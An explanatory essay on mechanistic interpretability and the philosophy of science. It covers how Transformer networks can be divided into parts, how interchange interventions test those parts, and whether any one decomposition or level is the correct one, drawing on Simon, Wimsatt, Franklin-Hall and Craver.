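# How to divide a neural network into mechanisms: levels, rival decompositions and the role of research aims

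## What does it mean to divide a neural network into parts, and what would make one division the right one?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers choose the training procedure and the network's overall shape, but they do not choose the steps by which the trained network turns a question into an answer, and they usually do not know what those steps are. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work them out. Its researchers record the numbers inside a trained network, change some of them, and try to establish which parts do what.

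A decomposition divides a system into parts whose organised interaction should explain what the system does. A car engine seems easy to divide because someone designed the pistons and valves as separate things and gave each a job. Nobody did this for the inside of a trained network. Its designers named some of its components, but these turn out to be poor guides to what the network is doing, and the replacements that researchers have proposed do not all agree. Some researchers hope to find that one division is the right one. Others, including philosophers of science, think that a network has many legitimate divisions and that the choice between them depends on the purpose of the inquiry.

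### The parts that the designers named

Most of the dispute concerns the Transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A Transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each position in the text then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, which has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself; every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back.

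Attention heads and MLP blocks do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions. It scores each position in the text so far for relevance to the current one, then copies a transformed version of the information at the high-scoring positions. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the neurons. A layer is one set of attention heads followed by one MLP block. GPT-2 small, a much-studied 2019 model from OpenAI, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

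Because components only ever add to the stream, its content after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum (leaving out a rescaling step):

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector for the original token, and the other terms are the outputs of the attention heads and MLP blocks up to that point. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this sum as central in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, because it lets researchers consider each component's contribution separately.

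Researchers can try to divide either a network's weights or its activations into parts. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training, and they stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input, so they change with every prompt. Layers are also different from levels of mechanism. A layer is a stage in a sequence of computation, whereas a level is a place in a hierarchy of parts and smaller parts, so layer 3 comes before layer 4 but is not part of it.

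### Mechanisms, features and circuits

Philosophers of science mostly agree that a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce a phenomenon, meaning the behaviour or capacity to be explained. On this definition, researchers can look for the mechanism by which GPT-2 small completes a certain kind of sentence or closes a bracket, but not for the mechanism of GPT-2 small as such.

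A full description of the system is not a mechanism either. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that one could in principle write a whole language model as a single enormous mathematical function. That description would be correct in every detail but would not explain why the model behaves as it does in a given context.

"Feature" is a more troublesome word because researchers use it for two things. It can mean a property of the input, such as a curve in an image or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge, or it can mean the thing inside the network that represents that property. The thing inside may be a neuron or a direction, which is a fixed pattern across all the numbers of a vector that can be present more or less strongly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) borrow philosophers'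 terms and call the property the content and the internal item the vehicle. Only the vehicle could be a part of the network, so finding that a model represents the Golden Gate Bridge doesn't show which part represents it.

If a network is drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges, a circuit is a subgraph that reproduces a given behaviour. This definition doesn't specify what the nodes should be. Barez and colleagues allow attention heads, MLP blocks and features in the internal sense, so two researchers can both find "the circuit" for the same behaviour but divide the network quite differently.

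### How to test a proposed part

Suppose someone claims that a certain component holds the name of the country when a model answers questions about capitals. Observing the component gives only weak evidence, because it can contain information that the network doesn't use there. A better test is to run the model on a prompt about the capital of France, save the component's activation, and substitute it for the component's own activation when the model runs on the same prompt about Germany. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, the component matters to the answer. Replacing an internal state with the state it would have had on another input, to see how the output changes, is called an interchange intervention or, in many papers, activation patching.

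With a proposed algorithm in hand one can go further and keep score. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to do by hand. The network takes two inputs, $p$ and $q$, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and has to report whether both are true. It has two internal units,

$$H_1 = 0.45p + 0.05q, \qquad H_2 = 0.05p + 0.5q,$$

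and it answers "true" when $H_1 + H_2 - 1$ is above zero. It gets all four possible inputs right. The proposed algorithm is the obvious one, on which $H_1$ holds $p$, $H_2$ holds $q$, and the output combines them.

Now suppose we run the network on $p=0$, $q=1$, which makes $H_2$ equal to 0.5, but we set $H_1$ to 0.45, its value on the input $p=1$, $q=0$. According to the algorithm, the network now has a true $p$ and a true $q$, so it should output "true". But the total is $0.45 + 0.5 - 1 = -0.05$, so it outputs "false". This happens because each unit carries a little of the other's input, and the network needs those small amounts to exceed the threshold.

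Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Three of the 16 swaps fail for each of the two units, so the network and the algorithm agree in 26 of 32 cases, an IIA of 81.25%. In the same paper, one more training step changes the weights slightly and raises the IIA to 100% without changing any of the network's four answers. So two networks can give the same answer to every input even though only one contains the proposed parts.

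### Why the obvious parts disappoint

Neurons were the first candidates for the parts of a network, partly because neuroscience had long treated the single cell as its basic unit. But one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by making each feature a direction across many neurons, so that features share neurons. Barez and colleagues warn that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons alone do not establish it, since they can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

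Even without superposition, the neurons may be the wrong axes. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) built another two-unit network for the same true-or-false task, with weights that rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so that each unit holds a blend of both. Interchange interventions give wrong answers if the two units are taken as the parts, but they all come out right if the axes are turned back by 20 degrees and the two resulting directions are taken as the parts. A researcher who looked only at single units would have reported that the network lacked the algorithm. The problem is worse in a Transformer's residual stream, where nothing in the design singles out one set of axes. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole stream, along with the matrices that connect to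 it, without changing the model's behavior.

Attention heads are not much better as units, because several heads can share one job and a single head can have several. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model nearly always prefers "Mary" to "John". A person could write the rule in a line, but their explanation involves 26 heads in seven groups. Three heads copy the correct name to the output, and four others steer those three away from the repeated name. Backup heads take up the copying only when the experimenters disable the regular ones, so a list of the heads at work depends partly on which heads have been disabled.

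In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) reject neurons, heads and layers as natural units. Layers seem too coarse, and some representations appear to extend over more than one of them. They also object that most of the proposed replacements divide up activations, whereas the mechanisms that act on the activations lie largely in the weights. But a network's parameters form one long vector with no obvious division into parts, which is the starting point of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), a paper that describes a method for splitting weights into components.

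### The hope for a correct list

There may still be a right division, even if it is hard to see. Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim as finding how best to carve a network "at its joints", a metaphor from Plato, who compared good classification to good butchery. Bereska and Gavves's definition of features reflects the same hope. They define features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, comparable to cells in an organism, which cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors.

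*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the most exact criteria for the right division of a network into parts. It calls a set of units canonical if it is unique (there are no rival versions), complete (it leaves out nothing necessary) and atomic (no unit is a compound of smaller ones). Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether any canonical units exist.

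These three conditions don't fully capture what people want. A list of all the individual weights meets them but explains nothing. It leaves nothing out, no weight can be split into simpler weights, and everyone who opens the file gets the same list. Leask and colleagues also ask for units that a person can understand one at a time and that together account for what the network does, which rules out the raw weights. This requirement differs from the other three because what a person can understand depends on the person. Bereska and Gavves see this difficulty and prefer a definition that does not require human intelligibility, so a feature no human could name would still count. Their definition keeps the list of units independent of the researcher, but risks producing a list nobody could use.

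### The philosophers' objection

Williams and colleagues think the hope rests on an unexamined assumption that a network has a unique, natural division into parts, regardless of what anyone wants to explain about it. They call this the assumption of the One True Decomposition, and they find it in phrases such as Bereska and Gavves's "the true, disentangled features" and in the talk of joints.

The assumption that a network has one true decomposition matters, they argue, because it affects how researchers interpret their results. If a method yields finer or coarser features depending on the experimenter's settings, researchers who hold this assumption see a defect in the method. Without the assumption, the same result might be quite ordinary.

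Their case against it begins with the fact that mechanisms in the life sciences contain other mechanisms. A neuroscientist may treat the firing of a nerve cell as a simple activity of one part in a larger mechanism. Someone else can explain the firing itself by another mechanism, in which ion channels open and close. Both descriptions are equally mechanistic, and the smaller parts are no more real than the larger ones. Which level matters most depends largely on the researcher's aim. For neural networks, the division that is useful for controlling outputs may not be the one that helps to understand generalisation or detect deception.

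On this account, researchers should therefore judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention across different research contexts, rather than by how well it mirrors the network's one real structure. This position is a form of explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system can require several models, each suited to a different aim.

This description is a little unfair to some interpretability researchers, as Williams and colleagues partly concede in a footnote. When Sharkey and colleagues write of joints, they add "for the purposes of interpretability", and they define understanding a network by what the knowledge lets one predict or achieve. They also note that researchers disagree about whether the finer and coarser features are a problem. But in the same review they say a central problem is how to "correctly decompose networks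 into atomic units", so both attitudes are present in the field, sometimes in one document.

A larger gap in the argument is that nesting shows that a system has several levels of mechanism, but not that any given level has more than one correct division. A biologist can accept organs, cells and molecules and still think that there is exactly one right way to divide a body into organs. The conclusion that there is no One True Decomposition in any sense therefore needs more support, and how much more depends on what the conclusion means.

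### Three things that "no unique decomposition" can mean

The slogan covers three claims, which need different evidence and have very different consequences.

Two descriptions can divide a network differently and both be true if they describe it at different levels. For example, some heads in GPT-2 small copy a name to the output. The account of the whole sentence task treats each of these heads as a single part with a single job. Elhage and colleagues look inside heads of this kind and separate two operations, one that determines which position the head copies from and one that determines what it copies. The second account fits inside the first. Someone who believes that a network has natural joints can accept this mild kind of plurality, since joints may come in several sizes.

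(b) *Cross-cutting divisions of the same system for different questions.* Neither division's parts fit inside the other's, as with a country's river basins and counties. Barez and colleagues describe two lines of circuit research that divide a model in this way. In one, researchers ask how a model performs a task in general, and look for a small set of heads or layers that recovers its performance on a whole dataset. In the other, they ask why the model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt, and trace features through the network for that input. Many heads can contribute to one feature and one head to many features, so neither division is a finer version of the other.

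If (b) is true, no single list of parts serves every question, which conflicts with the idea of canonical units. But the explanations do not contradict each other, and a division can still be wrong for the question it is supposed to answer. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, advise researchers to treat the choice of part as a hypothesis, constrained by the phenomenon and by evidence from neighbouring levels. For example, someone who finds a neuron selective for some property should check whether the computation survives in the rest of the population without it.

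(c) *Incompatible explanations can pass the same tests for the same question.* Suppose two researchers ask how GPT-2 small picks "Mary". One says the model drops whichever name has occurred twice, and the other says it drops the subject of the last clause. In all of Wang and colleagues' test sentences, the repeated name is that subject. The two hypotheses therefore assign the same value to "the name to drop" on every one of these sentences, and any interchange intervention that draws on them will give both hypotheses the same score. Yet the hypotheses are different accounts of what the model computes, and at most one is right.

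This is the serious kind of disagreement. In the example, it could be settled by testing a sentence whose repeated name is not the subject. It is less clear what to do when nobody can think of a test that separates the two explanations, or when the tests that the field accepts are too weak to do it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) treats this as a question of identifiability, that is, whether the criteria that researchers use are enough to fix a single explanation. No one has tried every input and intervention on a language model, so two explanations with equal scores so far can still give opposite predictions about the next prompt. If they agreed about every possible input and intervention, they may well differ only in wording.

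The standard that Williams and colleagues propose works well for (a) and (b), where researchers can choose the level or division that suits their purpose and use others for other purposes. In (c), it favors neither explanation, because both support prediction and intervention equally well on the evidence so far and the two researchers have the same purpose.

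## Why do philosophers of science say that complex systems can be divided in many ways?

Philosophers of biology argued for decades over whether a system can have more than one correct division at a single level, before anyone asked the same about neural networks. Their argument starts from a theory that most complex systems divide into natural parts.

### Strong links inside, weak links between

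The economist Herbert Simon, in *The architecture of complexity* (1962), proposed finding the blocks of a system by measuring how strongly each small piece affects every other piece, then looking for groups whose members affect one another strongly and pieces outside the group only weakly. He called a system with such groups nearly decomposable.

His example is a building with perfect insulation on the outside. Thick walls separate the rooms, thin partitions divide each room into cubicles, and a thermometer hangs in each cubicle. In a small version, cubicles $A_1$ and $A_2$ are in one room and $B_1$ and $B_2$ are in the next, with $B_1$ backing onto $A_1$ and $B_2$ onto $A_2$. The matrix below (with made-up numbers) shows how fast each cubicle's temperature moves towards a neighbour's, in degrees per hour per degree of difference.

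$$
\begin{array}{c|cccc}
 & A_1 & A_2 & B_1 & B_2 \\ \hline
A_1 & - & 1 & 0.01 & 0 \\
A_2 & 1 & - & 0 & 0.01 \\
B_1 & 0.01 & 0 & - & 1 \\
B_2 & 0 & 0.01 & 1 & -
\end{array}
$$

The blocks are plain to see, since the large numbers all fall inside a room. Suppose the four cubicles start at 30, 20, 10 and 0 degrees. If $w$ is the number for a partition and $\varepsilon$ the number for the wall, the temperatures after $t$ hours are

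$$T(t) = 15 \pm 10\,e^{-2\varepsilon t} \pm 5\,e^{-2wt}$$

The sign before the 10 is plus in room A and minus in room B. The sign before the 5 is plus in $A_1$ and $B_1$ and minus in the other two cubicles. After three hours, both cubicles in room A are at about 24.4 degrees and both in room B are at about 5.6, so the building's temperatures can now be described as well with two thermometers as with four. The difference between the rooms takes about 300 hours to shrink by the same proportion as the difference within each room did in three.

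Simon states two general results about such systems. Each block behaves over a short period almost as if the others were absent. Over a long period, the others affect it only through their overall state, which in the example of the rooms is the average temperature of the other room.

Now make the wall thinner and leave the partitions alone.

| Wall ($\varepsilon$) | Gap inside a room left after one hour | Gap between rooms left after one hour |
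|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 37% |
| 1 | 14% | 14% |

At 0.5 the blocks are blurred, because the rooms exchange a lot of heat before either has settled. At 1 the blocks are gone. Swapping the labels of $A_2$ and $B_1$ leaves the matrix unchanged, so pairing $A_1$ with $B_1$ is exactly as good as pairing it with $A_2$. The four cubicles are still there, but the flow of heat doesn't favour one way of grouping them.

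Near-decomposability comes in degrees, so researchers have to decide how weak a link must be before they can ignore it. Sometimes the decision is easy. Simon puts the energy of a typical covalent bond, the kind that holds a molecule together, at 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, and that of a hydrogen bond at about 10. In a substance with only these two kinds of bond, any cut-off between those values gives the same molecules. A cut-off below 10 gives larger clumps, but each clump is made of whole molecules, so the two divisions don't conflict.

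Simon also had a reason to expect blocks in nature. A thief trying combinations blindly on a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings, would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right setting, the thief needs about 500. Stable intermediate forms speed up evolution in a similar way, because later changes can build on partial successes. Complex things that contain such forms had time to appear, and most others did not.

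This is a good argument about what to expect, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a given system. Simon noted that household consumption is strongly linked to most industries, so the economy divides less neatly than it otherwise would. In an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, the philosopher Paul Cilliers called the assumption "a little optimistic". He pointed out that the links between blocks are nonlinear, which makes their effects hard to predict. A link that is usually weak may therefore sometimes have a large effect.

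### The behaviour comes first

Simon's method assumes that we know which interactions to measure. In the building, we measured heat because we wanted to explain temperatures. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman (1971), in *Articulation of Parts Explanation in Biology and the Rational Search for them*, put this dependence on what we want to explain at the centre of his account. An articulation of parts explanation shows how a system's parts and processes fit together to produce some behaviour. To find the parts, the biologist starts from a description of what the organism is doing. Winther (2006), in *Parts and theories in compositional biology*, explains that Kauffman called this an "adequate description" and that different descriptions lead to different decompositions.

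To explain how the heart pumps blood, a physiologist divides it into chambers that contract and valves that stop the blood from flowing back. To explain the timing of the beat, she needs the cells that fire spontaneously and the fibres that carry their signal, but not the valves. The heart is always both pumping blood and timing its beat, so its structure alone doesn't determine which division into parts is the correct one.

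Kauffman thought this also helps to explain where hypotheses come from. The behaviour a scientist wants to explain narrows the search before any experiment. Someone who wants to explain pumping, for example, already knows to look for something that squeezes and something that blocks the way back. Many philosophers at the time held that a scientist's new idea arrives in a flash and that nothing general can be said about how.

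According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), Kauffman was the first to state what philosophers now treat as a truism, that every mechanism is a mechanism *of* some phenomenon. Relevance to that phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism. This rules out the idea that a whole organism has a single mechanism, but not the idea that it has natural parts. Someone who believes in natural parts can reply that the heart has valves and pacemaker cells regardless of which phenomenon is being explained, and that each explanation might select the parts it needs from one complete list.

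### A rock and a fruit fly

A master list of parts works only if the lists from different sciences can be merged. In *Complexity and Organization*, the philosopher William Wimsatt (1974) argued that for some objects they can't be merged in any simple way. In a diagram that Winther reprints, he contrasts a piece of granite, whose decomposition he calls simple, with a fruit fly, whose decomposition he calls complex.

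Wimsatt calls a system descriptively complex when the boundaries drawn from different theoretical perspectives fail to coincide. Granite is simple by this definition. A grain of quartz differs from the flake of mica beside it in chemical composition, density and hardness, and all three change at the same edge, so a chemist and an engineer could map the rock separately and their maps would agree. In a fly, the boundaries differ between perspectives. An anatomist treats the wing as one organ, but its front and rear portions descend from two populations of cells that do not mix as the fly develops, and the line where they meet follows no vein. A developmental biologist therefore has good reason to draw a boundary that an anatomist has no reason to draw.

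Researchers with different perspectives may even disagree about what sort of thing a part is. Winther compares textbooks in several branches of biology and finds that a part can be a structure, a process, a mechanism or a function, depending on the field. Comparative morphologists, who study the forms of organisms, rarely mention mechanisms. Physiologists look for feedback loops that are running now, while developmental biologists look for changes that happen in order and cannot be reversed.

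Wimsatt's other notion, interactional complexity, concerns causes described from one perspective that have effects described from another. Suppose one electrical circuit in the building serves $A_1$ and $B_1$ and another serves $A_2$ and $B_2$. The electrician divides the building front to back, while the heating engineer divides it room by room, so the building is descriptively complex. If the heaters burn oil, this hardly matters, because each of them can work from a separate plan. If the heaters are electric, a blown fuse cools $A_1$ and $B_1$ and soon chills their neighbours through the partitions. Both ways of dividing the building are still correct, but the heating engineer now needs the electrician's plan as well to predict a room's temperature.

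A system is nearly decomposable, in Simon's sense, if it divides into blocks with respect to one set of interactions. His thick-walled building clearly does so for heat flow, and it can also do so for electricity, but with different blocks. Wimsatt differs from Simon in comparing the divisions that different sets of interactions produce.

One could still lay all the maps on top of each other and cut along every line. Each resulting fragment would fit inside a single part from every perspective, just as a country can be divided into areas that each belong to one river basin and one county. In the building, these fragments are the four cubicles. Such a list of small pieces may well exist even for a fly, but the pieces no longer serve the purposes for which anyone wanted parts. The heating engineer, who needed only two numbers after a few hours, would need four again, and a patch of wing that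 belongs to one organ and one cell lineage need not have a function of its own in either science. Wimsatt took up Simon's remark that "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist". A person can believe that the whole is nothing over and above its pieces and still have to study it in larger units.

Wimsatt also had in mind systems whose subsystems have evolved together. He quotes the ecologist Richard Levins, who described such systems and remarked that their subsystems are "not even obviously separable". In the same 2006 paper Wimsatt concludes that evolved systems may need several complementary decompositions, though this doesn't make all boundaries equally good. He calls a property aggregative if it doesn't depend on how the parts are organised. Mass is an example, because rearranging the pieces of a rock doesn't change its weight. He recommends that biologists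 find good boundaries by looking for the division under which a property comes closest to being aggregative. He also warns that approximations can make a system look more aggregative than it is.

There is some evidence that functional and anatomical divisions of an organism match. *Parts as proxies* (2014) claims that the number of types of part in an organism should track the number of functions it performs, closely enough for biologists to count parts when they cannot count functions. That would be surprising if functions were spread over an organism's anatomy without any pattern. However, the paper allows that several functions may use or overlap in the same part, so functional divisions could still often cut across anatomical ones in any particular organism.

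The two populations of cells in the fly's wing stayed separate long before anyone had a theory of development. A perspective determines only whether the line between them counts as a boundary between parts for the question at hand. Winther draws a stronger conclusion than this example requires. He holds that a perspective's scheme for dividing a system, which he calls a partitioning frame, brings into existence the kinds of parts it identifies.

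### Franklin-Hall's quarter-neuron

Scientists accept many ways of dividing Wimsatt's fly. Divisions that nobody accepts pose a harder problem, because it isn't easy to say what is wrong with them. The "new mechanists", philosophers who hold that explanation in biology consists largely in describing mechanisms, want explanations to carve systems at their joints, that is, to divide them where they are really divided. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, asks whether they have a standard for telling which divisions do this.

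Her example is a neuron's capacity to release neurotransmitter at one end when it receives neurotransmitter at the other. In the textbook explanation, transmitter molecules bind to channels in the cell's membrane and open them, and sodium rushes in. The sodium changes the voltage across the membrane, which opens further channels along the cell until the signal reaches the far end. Calcium then enters, and small sacs there release their neurotransmitter.

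Franklin-Hall then constructs three bad explanations of the same capacity. One cites a slight membrane vibration that always accompanies the binding but affects nothing later. Another describes the whole cell atom by atom. The third divides the neuron into four chunks, each with two possible states. Neurotransmitter changes the state of the first chunk, each chunk changes the next, and the last releases neurotransmitter.

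According to the new mechanists, an explanation must represent causes and not mere correlations, name the proper parts, and be at the right level. The causal requirement rules out the vibration, because the neuron would still release its transmitter if an experimenter damped the membrane so that it couldn't vibrate. Franklin-Hall also objects here, mainly to philosophers who explain causation by listing "activities" such as binding and opening without saying what they have in common. But she accepts that mechanists can borrow an account of causation from elsewhere, such as the interventionist account, on which a cause is something one could in principle manipulate to change its effect.

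The quarter-neurons meet that requirement. If we hold the second chunk in its resting state, the third never changes and the cell releases no transmitter. If we force the second chunk into its active state, the cell releases transmitter even though none has arrived. Every arrow in the quarter-neuron model represents a real causal relation. So if the model is a bad explanation, as nearly everyone would agree, the reason must be something other than false causal claims.

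Carl Craver, one of the leading new mechanists, gives four marks of a good part, and Franklin-Hall tries each of them on the quarter-neuron.

- *Scientists should be able to detect it with several independent devices.* Instruments detect properties such as the density of electrons in a region. The biologist who reads the image draws the outlines, and could draw them around a quarter-neuron.
- *Manipulating it should change something else.* It does.
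- *It should exist in normal conditions and not only in contrived or diseased ones.* A healthy neuron has four quarters.
- *It should have a stable cluster of properties.* This is the most promising of the four, but it is hard to say how much stability to demand.

If parts need only some stability, everything passes. If they must be as stable as possible, we end up with atoms, since proteins lose their shape in all but a narrow range of acidity. Franklin-Hall therefore tries a compromise on the mechanists' behalf, requiring a part's relevant properties to hold steady in all the conditions in which the whole behaviour does. A quarter-neuron still passes this test. It changes in some way whenever any molecule inside it changes, but the only property that matters to the explanation is its tendency to switch on when the chunk before it does, and that lasts as long as the neuron keeps working.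 One could object that this property is artificial, but that would require a theory of good properties, which the mechanists don't have.

Defining good parts as the ones that working scientists accept would get most cases right, but it would not explain why those parts are good. Franklin-Hall compares this to defining a species as whatever taxonomists call a species.

The requirement about levels depends on the one about parts, so it fails too. Many mechanists advise explaining a behaviour by the parts one level down, meaning the mechanism's immediate components. But without a way to tell components from arbitrary chunks, researchers can't use this advice to decide where to stop dividing the mechanism.

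The quarter-neuron model seems worse than the textbook explanation partly because it supports fewer predictions. Pufferfish poison blocks sodium channels, so the textbook explanation implies that a poisoned neuron will stop firing. The quarter-neuron model implies nothing about the poison because it doesn't include channels. But the number of predictions can't be the only criterion, because an atom-by-atom description covers even more interventions and would then replace the textbook explanation. A biologist who prefers channels has to say which predictions she needs, and that depends on her purposes.

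### Where interests come in, and where they stop

Craver has a further test for parts, called mutual manipulability. On this test, something inside a system belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing it would change the behaviour, and changing the behaviour would change it. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote the example of blood flow in the brain, which increases in certain regions when people perform a mental task. Brain scanners rely on this increase, but Craver denies that it is part of the mechanism for the task, because people could still do the task if something prevented the increase.

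The example also shows how human interests help to set the boundaries of a mechanism. If the phenomenon is the image on the scanner's screen, then the increase in blood flow is a part, since the image would be different without it. The verdict differs from the earlier one because we are explaining a different phenomenon, even though the brain is the same. Franklin-Hall makes the general point that "no behavior is delivered to us by the world". On this account, though, people's interests determine only what they choose to explain. They then have to find out by experiment whether blood flow makes a difference to it.

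Baumgartner and Casini set out technical problems with mutual manipulability. The test requires us to imagine a change to the behaviour as a whole that affects the parts only through that behaviour. No such change is possible, because a behaviour of the whole cannot change unless some of its parts change too, and whatever alters the whole already alters those parts directly.

Craver and two colleagues replaced the test in 2021. They treat a behaviour as a relation between an input and an output, and argue that three experiments are together enough to show that something belongs to the mechanism between them. Preventing its activity must disturb the output, stimulating it must produce the output, and supplying the input must activate it. Its activity must also be of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all three experiments.

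Baumgartner and Casini have several objections to the replacement:

1. *It can't exclude anything.* A person with one kidney removed regulates the concentration of the blood normally, because the other kidney compensates. Craver and his colleagues still want to count both kidneys as parts, so they say that passing the experiments is sufficient but not necessary. (The backup heads in GPT-2 small raise the same difficulty.) But then failing them shows nothing, and a scientist cannot use them to strike an item off the list.
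2. *It can let in the wrong things.* Imagine something that responds to the input only under one background condition, while the output responds to it only under others. An experimenter who ran the three experiments under different conditions could see all of them succeed. Yet no influence would ever have passed from the input through this thing to the output.
3. *It has trouble with fixed supports.* The bottom bracket of a bicycle holds the axle of the pedals in place. Craver and his colleagues count it as a part of the mechanism that turns pedalling into motion, although pedalling doesn't cause it to do anything. If it counts because the bicycle couldn't move without it, then so does gravity. Baumgartner and Casini see no good way to keep the bracket and drop gravity, short of saying that the bracket is part of the bicycle. The new theory had given up that kind of appeal to the whole object.

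Baumgartner and Casini prefer a rival they call the No De-Coupling theory. They argue that it achieves Craver's original aims of distinguishing being a part from being a cause and separating the parts from everything else.

None of this rules out the quarter-neuron, however. Franklin-Hall checks it against mutual manipulability and finds that it passes on every reading of the conditions she can construct. It also passes the three newer experiments: blocking the second chunk prevents transmitter release, stimulating it causes release, and exposing the neuron to transmitter activates the chunk. Researchers use such tests to find out whether a part they have already outlined matters to the behaviour. The tests can show that blood flow doesn't belong in the explanation of a mental task, but they weren't designed to show that a channel has a better outline than a quarter of a cell.

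### Better outlines

Some mechanists have used Simon's method to decide where one part ends and another begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists his criterion, near-decomposability, among the standards for parts that philosophers have proposed. This criterion gives a fairly good reason not to count a quarter of a neuron as a part. A cut a quarter of the way along the cell runs through continuous membrane, and the membrane just before the cut affects the membrane just after it as strongly as it affects anything on its own side.

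But the standard would also reject parts that biologists want to keep. In the textbook explanation, a population of voltage-gated channels opens and lets in sodium. These channels sit apart in the membrane and interact mostly through a voltage that other things in the cell also affect. They form a group because they are the same kind of molecule and do the same thing, and a matrix of interaction strengths wouldn't show this. Other proposals on the encyclopedia's list have similar problems. Stuart Glennan once required that one could, in principle, take a part out of its mechanism and study it elsewhere, which seems too strict for the short-lived parts of some biochemical processes.

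*Good Parts and the Explanatory Mosaic of Science* (2022), a conference paper, responds directly to the charge that mechanists cannot exclude arbitrary parts. On this view, a part is good because of its place in the "explanatory mosaic", a network of robust explanatory relations across science. This would favour the sodium channel over the second quarter of a neuron, which appears in no other explanation, because sodium channels also help to explain how muscles contract and why a dentist's injection stops pain.

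This differs from the appeal to scientific approval, because channels explain numbness whether or not anyone has endorsed them, and a scientist could discover that a respected part has no such connections. It does risk circularity, however. Franklin-Hall wanted to know what makes an explanation good, and the mosaic answer relies on other explanations, which must themselves be good. Someone who divided neurons into quarters could, with enough patience, also explain muscle contraction in terms of quarter-muscles, and so build a rival mosaic. To dismiss it, one would have to say that ours is simpler, more useful or more unifying. Those are respectable reasons, but they go beyond the causal facts about neurons. The standard also works best for parts that recur in many systems scientists have already studied, and helps less with a new kind of system.

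### Systems that may not come apart at all

In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero (2013) argue that some of the systems neuroscientists study have no good division, whereas everyone discussed so far has assumed that a complex system has at least one. They take mechanistic explanation to rest on decomposition, which breaks a system into parts, and localisation, which assigns each job to a particular part. They argue that both strategies fail in some explanations in systems neuroscience. If they are right, mechanists must either broaden their idea of a mechanism to include these cases or admit that some good explanations in biology are not mechanistic.

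The two failures are distinct, because localisation can fail in a system that decomposes well. A traffic jam on a motorway can creep backwards while every car in it moves forwards. The jam consists of cars, but no particular car has the function of moving it, and after ten minutes all the original cars have left. The spacing of the cars and how late the drivers brake explain the jam's movement. Similarly, the building with the thin wall still has four cubicles after its blocks have vanished.

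Decomposition would fail as well only if no choice of parts helped to explain the behaviour, which is much harder to establish. An explanation that mentions no parts doesn't establish this, since someone may later find a useful set of parts. Silberstein and Chemero's cases can more easily show that scientists sometimes explain a behaviour well without having such a set.

Mechanists have largely broadened their definition of a mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, many now use a minimal definition that allows any degree of near-decomposability and does not require the parts to have clear locations. This keeps most of neuroscience within the theory, but it makes the definition less helpful for choosing between divisions. Once somebody has chosen which interactions to measure, near-decomposability gives a reason to draw boundaries in some places and not in others, and the minimal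 definition makes near-decomposability optional.

The case from biology therefore supports a moderate claim. Causal facts rule out the vibrating membrane, and once somebody has said what needs explaining, they also rule out whatever makes no difference to it. More than one division remains, because ion channels and quarter-neurons both stand in the causal relations that the theory requires. Some further standard might still single out one division, since Franklin-Hall shows that the mechanists lack a standard for good parts, but not that there can't be one. The remaining divisions in these examples also don't give incompatible answers to the same question, because a neuron has both channels and quarters, and a fly's wing is one organ with two lineages of cells.

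## What are levels of mechanism, and is one of them the real one?

A sodium channel is part of a neuron and a neuron is part of a brain, so people say the three are at different levels. Philosophers once hoped a single set of levels would cover all of nature. In 1958 Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam proposed six: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular organisms and social groups. Each level would have its own science, and everything at that level would be made of things from the level just below.

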